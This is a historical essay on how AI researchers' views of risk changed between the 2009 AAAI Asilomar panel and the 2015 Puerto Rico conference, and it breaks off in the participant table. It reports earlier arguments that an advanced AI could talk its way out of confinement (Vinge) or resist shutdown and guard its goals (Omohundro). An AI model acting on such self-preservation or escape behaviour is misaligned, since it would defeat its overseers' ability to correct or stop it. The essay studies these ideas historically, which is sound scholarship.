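# The 2009 AAAI Asilomar Panel and the 2015 Puerto Rico Conference: What Changed in AI Researchers' Views of Risk

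## Background: the dispute over thinking machines before 2009

Since the early 1950s a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that machines might become more intelligent than people and escape human control. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society of AI researchers, set up a panel to examine this idea and other questions about the long-term future of the field. The computer scientists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. Their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism among the panellists about both runaway self-improvement by machines and a large-scale loss of control. In January 2015 both men were among the first to sign an open letter from a new non-profit, the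 Future of Life Institute, calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial.

The signers may have changed their minds, but their signatures alone do not show this, because a person can doubt that a disaster is likely and still want somebody to study it.

### The intelligence explosion and loss of control

In 1951, Alan Turing was telling audiences that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people "should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this passage among the early statements of the worry. Later writers took up the version by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.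 Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open how much each round of improvement would add to a machine's intelligence. Progress accelerates if each gain makes the next one easier to find, but it levels off if the easy gains run out first, as generally happens with technologies. A sceptic can therefore accept that machines will help to design machines, as they already did in a limited way in 1965, without expecting an intelligence explosion.

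An intelligence explosion does not by itself mean that people lose control, and Good was hopeful. He opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the sentence sometimes drop this condition. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, included it but thought Good had passed too quickly over its implications. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

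The argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to loss of control also assumes that the machine's aims will conflict with ours and that we will be unable to restrain it. Vinge mainly defended the second assumption. He argued that a machine could escape even if its makers locked it up and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. If it thought a million times faster than they did, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and over some years of its own time it could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought that building rules into its mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it plainly less capable than a machine without them, and competitors would build the more capable kind.

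The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case for conflicting aims in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He argued that a system will tend to study and improve its own workings because this helps it pursue its goal. It will also tend to express its goals as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. It will tend to protect that function from alteration, protect itself from damage and gather resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach that way. On this account, a machine could resist being switched off without any malice, because being switched off would interfere with its goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had given a similar example of a machine that uses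 up the Earth to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Others found this preposterous. Mark Waser argued the same year that intelligent systems will tend towards ethical behaviour, so more capable systems should be less dangerous. Neither man had a mathematical model or an experiment to settle the point, and the disagreement in 2008 was entirely philosophical.

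People who doubt one of these ideas need not doubt the others. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid increase in machine intelligence. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off AI systems whose actions matter on a large scale. Good's docile machine would produce an intelligence explosion without loss of control. People could also lose control without an explosion, by handing decisions over several decades to software they depend on too much to turn off.

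### The singularity, and Bill Joy's warning

The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in a 1950s conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which, he thought, our existing models of the world would be useless for prediction. He expected such intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from large computer networks that might "wake up", from people joined so closely to computers that they counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain directly.

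Vinge based his dates mostly on the growth of computing power, and he conceded that they could be badly wrong. He described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants put hardware equal to the human brain ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he wrote, the singularity might never come. He was more dismissive of the idea that governments might prevent it, arguing that every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

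The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the idea more optimistically and brought it to a much larger audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil and those who agreed with him expected very intelligent machines to bring longer lives and great wealth. The New York Times reported in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that this vision had caught on in Silicon Valley, where a Singularity University began offering courses that summer. Horvitz told the paper that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. AI researchers in 2009 therefore encountered the intelligence explosion alongside promises of near-immortality, and scepticism about "the singularity" could be aimed at either idea.

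Bill Joy's warning had reached the public earlier, in April 2000, when he argued in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make human beings an endangered species. He was hard to dismiss because he was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. He cited the experience of the atomic scientists as a warning of how quickly such work can escape its creators' control. Senior people in computing replied to the article. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, began his reply by describing Joy as worried about whether humanity would have any future at all. AI was only part of Joy's subject, though, and a reader could share his alarm about engineered organisms while thinking intelligent robots were a very long way off.

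### The state of the argument and of AI in 2008

Few people pressed the case in 2008, and most of them worked outside mainstream AI research. The Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had formed around the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A few years later, his chapter with Yudkowsky, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the safety of AI as it approaches human intelligence separately from the problem of ensuring that an AI more intelligent than people uses that intelligence for good. Omohundro is a partial exception because he is a computer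 scientist, but his paper appeared at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a new meeting for people who wanted to build machines with human-level abilities in all areas.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, Selman wrote that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had felt them to be too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. He was explaining a change of mood and may have exaggerated the contrast, but the professions of the people involved support his account.

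AI researchers had also made some embarrassing forecasts. A review of early predictions by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon as expecting a computer to be world chess champion within ten years; it took about forty. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, to within a factor of 1.5. This record gave cautious scientists reason to discount later confident dates, including Vinge's.

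The machines of the time also gave little cause for alarm. The New York Times led its 2009 story with a robot from the company Willow Garage that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself. Humans flew military drones by remote control. Horvitz had built a voice system that asked patients about their symptoms, and when a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the on-screen face replied that it was sorry to hear that. The scientists at Asilomar judged that computer worms and viruses that nobody could eradicate had reached a "cockroach" stage of intelligence. They discussed self-driving cars and software assistants as future threats to jobs, and speech synthesis good enough to impersonate a person as something criminals might one day exploit. Machine vision was still poor, and Selman did not report that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" until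 2015.

All this made it reasonable to think that human-level AI was far away. It is much less relevant to Vinge's and Omohundro's arguments about systems that did not yet exist, because a door-opening robot is poor evidence of how such systems would behave.

### The Asilomar meeting of 1975

AAAI chose the Asilomar Conference Grounds, on the Californian coast, to recall an earlier meeting where biologists had discussed the dangers of their own research. Selman's slides describe the 2009 meeting as modelled on the biologists' meeting, and people have compared the Puerto Rico conference with it too.

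The biologists' alarm began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying a cancer-causing gene might spread from a laboratory worker to everybody else. Pollack contacted Berg, who at first saw no real danger. But Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

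By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked, and several groups were planning to go further. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile science would have to wait. The moratorium was voluntary, and the National Library of Medicine records that everyone observed it.

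About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records their agreement that most of the work should proceed, with containment to match the estimated risk. The four levels of containment ranged from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to air locks, showers on the way out and the filtering or burning of exhaust air. As a further safeguard, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out some experiments for the time being, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

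The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. Congress never made them law, but the institutes paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Yi reports that critics fault the participants for reducing a social and ethical question to a technical one, and say that commercial interests were already working against restraint. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin.

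Neither the biologists in 1975 nor the AI researchers in 2009 had demonstrated the danger they were discussing. But the biologists could name the experiments that worried them, explain how these would cause harm, and list physical precautions. A laboratory might have done one of those experiments the following month. Nobody in 2009 could point to an AI experiment whose postponement would prevent an intelligence explosion, although Horvitz suggested that some research might belong in a high-security laboratory. The AI researchers had nothing comparable to stop, so it would be a mistake to read much into their not declaring a moratorium.

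### How a change of mind would show

Establishing that AI researchers changed their minds between 2009 and 2015 would ideally take answers from the same people, in both years, to the same question in much the same words. The panel and the open letter do not provide this. AAAI picked 25 researchers for its panel, while anybody could sign the letter. The panellists considered, among other things, how likely certain outcomes were, and the signers endorsed a programme of research.

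Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who sat on the panel, told The New York Times that the February meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out, above all about the vast quantities of data that companies and others collect on people's private lives. His account could easily mislead, because the change concerned privacy and he gave no sign of having moved towards Joy or Kurzweil.

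Wording can mislead in the same way. A researcher may dismiss "the singularity" because the word brings Kurzweil to mind, yet consistently agree that engineers should be able to switch off what they build. Selman's slides summarise the feeling of 2009 as "no high urgency for immediate action", a judgement about timing that is compatible with almost any view of the eventual danger.

Any comparison of views therefore has to track the people, the question and the wording separately. The best evidence of a change would be a 2009 panellist later giving a different estimate of the likelihood of losing control. A panellist's signature on a call for research is weaker evidence, because a sceptic could also have signed it. Surveys of other researchers can show that opinion in the field changed, but not whether any panellist changed their mind.

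## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 and its interim report

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, as president of AAAI, commissioned a year-long study of how AI might affect society in the long run. He told The New York Times that AAAI would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and people very concerned about intelligent machines. The technorati were presumably the Silicon Valley enthusiasts whose hopes he compared to the Rapture. He did not mention any accident or surprising experiment as a reason for the study. In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman gave much the same reason, writing that some panellists saw a perception of urgency among non-experts. Their example was Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

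Horvitz and Selman's panel was largely the profession's reply to outsiders, but it was meant to cover much more. According to its web page, the members would consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that match or surpass human abilities. They would ask whether such successes might disrupt society, respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent computers, and study the economic, legal and ethical questions. They would also discuss what people could do in advance, such as writing guidelines for research or policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

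The wording of the terms of reference leans slightly towards reassurance. The panel's report was to deal with "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", and a committee that starts from anxieties will naturally wonder whether it can calm them. But the members also had to judge whether the concerns were valid, and the terms referred them to the writings of I. J. Good and Vinge, so Horvitz had left the answer open, at least on paper.

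### Members and meeting

Horvitz and Selman sat on the panel with 23 others: David McAllester, Milind Tambe, David Waltz, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, Peter Stone, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich, Tom Dean, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Michael Wellman, David Parkes, Sarit Kraus, Toru Ishida, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Diana Spears, Edwina Rissland and Margaret Boden. Nearly all of them were known for their AI research. Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Rissland, who worked on AI and law, added some expertise from other disciplines.

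In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked that no one from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral rules or moral judgement into machines, had been at the event. Both specialised in the field and had a book on it out that year, so they were partly pointing to their own absence, but the observation is fair. The panel also reviewed the case for an intelligence explosion without any of the writers who had made it, such as Vinge, Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

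The panellists talked by email and telephone for several months before they met at Asilomar. The caption on AAAI's group photograph dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while The New York Times put it on 25 February. The caption is probably right, since it comes from the organisers. The photograph shows 19 people, and the six panellists missing from it are Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone. They presumably took part in the earlier discussions, but findings attributed to the panel may in practice be those of the members who travelled to Asilomar.

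The panel first presented its work to other AI researchers on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The programme notice, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz as speakers. Tambe and Waltz each chaired one of the panel's three subgroups. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, is not listed, perhaps because he was not free that week. His absence made the audience less likely to hear his opinion, which differed sharply from the one Horvitz and Selman published a month later.

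### Shorter-term, ethical and legal questions

Most of the panel's recommendations had little to do with runaway machines. Waltz's subgroup on ethics and law considered systems that might one day choose a patient's treatment or a weapon's target, or advise the people who do. Its members discussed who should be liable when such a system does something damaging that nobody foresaw. They also discussed machines that look human and convincingly express emotion, and what it would mean for a machine to seem to care for someone when it has no feelings. They wanted more research on these questions and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which would have partly answered Wallach and Allen's complaint.

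Tambe's subgroup dealt with what Horvitz and Selman called "rough edges", the places where AI already affected society or soon would. It recommended more work on using AI to protect people's privacy. It also wanted machines that work well with people by explaining their reasoning, goals and uncertainty, and by handing control back smoothly when they should. A driver who has to take the wheel from an automated car at short notice has a control problem of this everyday kind, which is different from a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

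The subgroup's most forward-looking discussion was about crime. Malware might one day learn and reason about particular people over long periods, drawing on more and more sources of information, and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they knew of no one who had done this yet, but they reported a shared view that researchers should prepare for it through work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection, "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, described this as a warning about "criminal AI" that might come from governments as well as private groups.

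The panel was willing to act against criminal uses of AI before there was evidence of them, but it considered an intelligence explosion unlikely. There was no example of either danger in 2009, so a lack of evidence was not by itself the panel's reason for calling a danger unlikely. The panel may have treated the two differently because criminals already used computer viruses, which made criminal uses of AI easy to imagine, and because the countermeasures were extensions of existing research. An intelligence explosion had no such precedent.

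### The missing forecasts

AAAI had given Tambe's subgroup a different task, which the panel's web page lists as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The IJCAI programme still described it that way in July. The August interim report called the group the "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges", and Horvitz and Selman did not explain the change.

The interim report gives no date or range of dates for human-level AI, no probability, and no list of the advances that would have to come first. Its only statements about timing are general, such as that AI researchers will produce numerous innovations "over the next several decades". McAllester's subgroup had the word "pace" in its title, but Horvitz and Selman reported nothing about pace from it. The panellists may have disagreed too widely to publish a figure, or the poor record of earlier predictions may have deterred them. Either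 reason would be understandable, but the omission leaves a large gap in a study whose terms of reference began with the nature and timing of AI's successes. It also makes the panel's scepticism hard to compare with any later survey that asked for dates.

Later summaries by two panellists come a little closer to stating a finding about timing. Grosz (2015) wrote the slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* for the Stanford study that grew out of the panel. She listed "technical surprises that might lead to jump in capabilities" among the 2009 findings and gave deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, as an example. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, presented the same finding as advice to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning.

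If the panel reached this conclusion in 2009, it was a good one, since a jump of this kind followed within a few years. But the interim report does not mention deep learning or warn of sudden jumps. Selman, the other chair, told the Puerto Rico conference that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. These accounts could both be true if the panel discussed surprises in general and Grosz added the example later. Slides from 2015 are not enough, though, to credit the panel with foreseeing deep learning.

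### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion and loss of control

McAllester's subgroup took up the ideas that had led Horvitz to convene the panel. Horvitz and Selman described its subject as concerns "expressed by lay people" and explored for decades in science fiction. They associated the hopeful view with Kurzweil and the fearful view with popular novels and films in which robots escape control. The panellists reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, but the interim report does not name Good, Vinge or Omohundro, or mention that a statistician and a computer scientist had argued for these possibilities in scholarly papers.

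The central sentence records "overall skepticism" about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". "Overall" implies that some panellists thought otherwise, but Horvitz and Selman did not give numbers or describe a vote. "Large-scale" leaves room for smaller failures of control, which Tambe's and Waltz's subgroups took seriously. The sentence gives no time frame, so it could mean that these things will not happen for fifty years or that they never will.

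Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons and did not answer the arguments of Good, Vinge or Omohundro. An AI researcher could have replied to Good that research needs experiments, money and time as well as intelligence, and to Omohundro that designers can build a system without open-ended goals. Panellists may have made such replies in their emails or at Asilomar, but the published text includes none of them.

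According to the New York Times, which interviewed some of the attendees, the researchers agreed that they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Vinge had suggested that large computer networks might wake up, so their doubt about the internet addresses one of his routes to the singularity, but not the more obvious one, in which people deliberately build a very intelligent system. But the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

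Horvitz and Selman did not record why their colleagues doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, so readers of the interim report cannot tell which of them later had grounds to change their minds. Some sceptics think that machines will never reason as humans do. Others think that this is many decades away, that each round of self-improvement would yield less than the one before, or that engineers will keep very capable machines under control. Rapid progress after 2009 should have troubled anyone who had relied on human-level AI being far away, but it would have meant little to someone who believed that human thought is not computation. The comparison with HAL suggests that many of the panel's sceptics thought human-level AI was far away, but it is thin evidence.

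The panel also recommended research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems. Horvitz and Selman reported a "shared sense" that better methods would be valuable, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Verifying a system means checking, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will behave as its specification requires. The panellists reviewed existing work on rules for autonomous systems, which Horvitz and Selman compared to the Laws of Robotics that restrain the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In the interim report, they justified the research on understanding and verifying systems by the general need to avoid surprises. In 2014, Horvitz explicitly linked advances in this area to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines.

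A second recommendation had less support. "Some panelists" wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. Horvitz and Selman added that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely such events were, what risks they carried and how they might turn out.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice that follows it. The subgroup suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to teach people outside the field about the promise of AI and direct their attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on. Yet if the term still needed a definition and research on the likelihood still lay ahead, it is unclear how the panellists knew that the likelihood was low. They may have relied on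 professional judgement, but they gave no figure. "Low" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, which would call for very different responses to a possible catastrophe. It is also odd that Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but did not include it in their report.

### Graceful progress and the contrast with 1975

Horvitz and Selman hoped at first to write something like the biologists' statement of 1975, which was short, clear and easy for both scientists and the public to follow. They admitted that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They wrote that the symbolism of the site went no further than the general idea that scientists have a responsibility to society. The biologists had met during a moratorium and urgently needed to decide what to do, whereas AI had shown "relatively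 graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers were openly somewhat disappointed with the pace.

This is the nearest thing to an argument for the panel's calm, and it was reasonable about urgency, since a field that has moved slowly for decades probably does not need emergency rules this year. It is weaker as an argument that loss of control is unlikely, because slow progress can still lead to very capable machines. It also assumes that the pace will stay much the same, whereas Good argued that progress would speed up once machines could do the research. Anyone who accepts Good's argument would expect progress to look gradual for a long time before the explosion begins, so the record up to 2009 could not show whether the pace would stay the same.

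Horvitz and Selman noted that AI methods were still improving and that companies were putting them to practical use faster, in some cases on a large scale. People were relying more on automation, and new software toolkits would soon give developers outside the research community access to sophisticated methods. These were all reasons to pay more attention to AI's effects on society, but none led Horvitz and Selman to suggest that the research itself might accelerate.

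Unlike the biologists, the AI panel had no experiments to stop or restart, so it could report a general mood and leave disagreements unresolved without practical consequence.

### McAllester's view of the singularity

One of those disagreements became public within days of the first press reports. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, knew several of the panellists and had once worked for Waltz. In his blog post *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009), he described a conversation with McAllester, then head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Fortnow reported that McAllester would not commit to a date but thought the singularity could come in the next couple of decades and would "definitely happen eventually".

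McAllester described two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people could easily hold a conversation with a computer. They would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was an "AI chain reaction", the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion, in which a computer makes a better version of itself and that version does the same. He thought computers would need this chain reaction before they could do everything people can do.

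So McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that examined the intelligence explosion, thought it was certain and possibly quite near in the same summer that Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about it. Both can be true, since "overall" allows for a dissenting chair, but a reader of the interim report would hardly guess that the dissenter had led the discussion. Fortnow's post is short and second-hand, and it contains nothing about whether McAllester expected people to lose control. McAllester may have thought the chain reaction would turn out well, so his view is evidence of disagreement over the intelligence explosion but much weaker evidence of alarm.

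Fortnow disagreed. He noted that McAllester's argument assumed that "humans are just fancy computers", and he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine could do, so there would never be a singularity. The first reader to comment on the substance compared this to the belief of nineteenth-century chemists that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Selman later recalled that warnings about AI had come from outside the field. That was broadly true, but in this exchange McAllester, a leading AI researcher, expected the singularity, while Fortnow, who worked in another branch of computer science, did not.

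Later accounts of the panel give more weight to disagreement. Grosz noted that AI researchers disagreed about the potential for disruption and loss of control. Horvitz summarised the longer-term findings as "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" and a need to study the specification, robustness and control of systems' behaviour. He also mentioned guidelines for research and the relevance of containment, meaning physical or technical barriers around a dangerous system. Neither repeated the panel's overall scepticism or its view that radical outcomes were unlikely.

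Grosz and Horvitz were writing after the open letter of January 2015, when the subject had become more respectable, and this may have affected how they remembered 2009. Or they may have been reporting disagreements that the interim report had played down. McAllester's remarks support the second explanation, because he made them in July 2009. The emphasis on containment also has some support from the time, since Horvitz had already told The New York Times that some research might belong in a high-security laboratory.

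The panel was more dismissive in its advice to the public than in its advice to researchers. Horvitz and Selman treated the fear of losing control largely as a misunderstanding for experts to correct, and they traced it to films and novels instead of answering the scholars who had argued that it was justified. A journalist who asked whether there was anything to worry about would have received a fairly confident no. Yet the panel gave the subject one of its three subgroups, recommended work on verifying what complex systems do, and at least raised the idea of studying intelligence explosions directly. A researcher who wanted to work on the safety of advanced AI could have quoted the interim report in support.

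### Press coverage and later replies

Most of the public heard nearly the opposite. The New York Times ran its story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, on 25 July 2009, before the interim report came out. It described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and reported that they were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. India's Deccan Herald carried the same text under the headline *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*. The technology site Gizmodo wrote that many of the scientists "worried openly" that robots able to kill people were already here.

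The alarm came partly from the scientists themselves. Horvitz had told the paper that he wanted research to improve society rather than move it towards a technological catastrophe, and Tom Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. The article later reported the scientists' doubts about superintelligence, but its headline and first paragraphs combined several moderate worries about jobs, crime and military drones with a much larger one that the panel largely rejected. Fortnow thought it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

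Others thought the worry itself was absurd. Gizmodo quoted the technology investor Chris Dixon, who wrote that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress, not worried about too much". His view was closer to the interim report than the headline was, since Horvitz and Selman also wrote that the field's pace was disappointing. Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' meeting in 1975, was more sympathetic to the panel. He told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before the two sides become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food. If the panel hoped to calm people by engaging them early, its first news coverage was a poor start.

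The interim report drew less attention, and some of those who took the intelligence explosion seriously came across it only later. On an online discussion forum, one of them quoted the passage about the low likelihood of radical outcomes and complained of finding nothing published by AAAI to justify it. The interim report does not give a justification.

Two more considered replies appeared in 2012, when Springer reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report in the scholarly essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, with short comments by other writers. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that people who have waited a long time for one tend to think only about the narrow systems they already have. He thought a breakthrough might still come in the not so distant future and that neuroscience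 was the most promising source, citing deep learning as a method that had drawn on it.

Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and consider what would follow. He asked how long people would have before they could no longer control the development of such machines, and whether anyone could keep the technology from hostile groups. He did not claim to know the answers, but warned that dismissing these possibilities might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He objected that the panel had reasoned from the state of the field in 2009 to a conclusion about machines unlike any that existed then. This is a fair criticism of the passage on graceful progress, although Arel did not argue that the breakthrough was likely.

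Vinge was the best-known writer to predict the singularity, which the panel had doubted, but his comment was friendly and he did not contest the panel's scepticism. He agreed that AI research is only one part of a much larger human effort to improve computing, communication and automation, and that better tools for collaboration matter. He considered such tools, along with continued discussion, the most important means of ensuring a good outcome. He also thought that the singularity differed from climate change because avoiding disaster was only part of the subject, and more and more people would join in, "mostly for happy reasons". He was considerably less gloomy than in his 1993 essay and did not call for urgent work on control.

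The panel's final report apparently never came out, and neither did the fuller explanation that its members had recommended giving to the public. In July 2009 The New York Times wrote that a report from the meeting was expected later that year. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August that the final report "has not yet been issued", and the reprint three years later kept the same sentence. AAAI's page for the panel still links only to the chairs' report, the slides from the IJCAI briefing and the newspaper article.

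## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, nearly six years after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar. The organisers asked their guests to identify research that would help people enjoy the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls, whereas AAAI had asked its panel to judge, among other things, whether fears about AI were justified.

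### Organisers and funding

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, and none of its five founders was an established AI researcher. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were physicists, Meia Chita-Tegmark did research in psychology, Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who had helped build Skype. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn, the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the funding and organisational support. Tallinn had also co-founded the centre, at Cambridge University, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, to study dangers that could wipe out humanity.

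In his talk at the conference, Tallinn described how he came to the subject. In March 2009, about a month after the Asilomar meeting, he talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours and left convinced that Yudkowsky had a serious argument that advanced AI would turn out badly by default. But hardly anyone influential was listening, so Tallinn concluded that the argument needed "reputational support" from people and institutions that others already trusted. Founding the Cambridge centre was one way to provide it. He also invested in AI companies to "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about safety. One was DeepMind, a London company whose co-founder Demis Hassabis he had approached at a conference in early 2011. He joined its board and later invested in Vicarious, a Californian start-up.

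The eleven members of the conference's scientific committee gave it considerable credibility. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who had written the standard AI textbook together, and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were also members, as were the roboticist Murray Shanahan, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Tegmark. The other two were Horvitz and Selman, whom the institute introduced as co-chairs of the AAAI panel. This link to the panel added authority to a meeting where people would discuss how to prevent loss of control, although the panel had reported scepticism about that risk.

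The committee members thought the subject worth a conference, but their membership does not show how worried they were. Tallinn told the audience that DeepMind had been instrumental in organising the conference. DeepMind's support is also weaker evidence of a change in the field than it looks, because Tallinn and another investor, Luke Nosek, had been raising safety with the company for several years, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines.

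The organisers admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally allows people to repeat what they heard at a meeting but not to reveal who said it. The institute promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission, and explained that it wanted candid and constructive discussion. The New York Times's alarmed story about the 2009 panel gave the organisers good reason to be careful. Tallinn wanted the press to spread sound arguments, but warned against "fuelling public hysteria" and against damaging the trust between AI researchers and people who worked on safety.

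Because of this privacy, the record is thin. Of the 17 speakers on the programme, 13 let the institute post their slides or text. The exceptions were Hassabis, Elon Musk and the law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. The institute published no account of the panel discussions or of the smaller sessions, where sceptics would have had the best chance to object. The record therefore shows what most speakers had prepared, but not how the audience replied or whether anyone changed their mind at the conference.

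### The participants

The Future of Life Institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 short biographies. The table lists each person under the first class that fits, reading from the top.

| Class | Rule for inclusion | People |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk and AI-safety organisations | Founders and staff of the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Cambridge centre, whatever other job they held | 19 |
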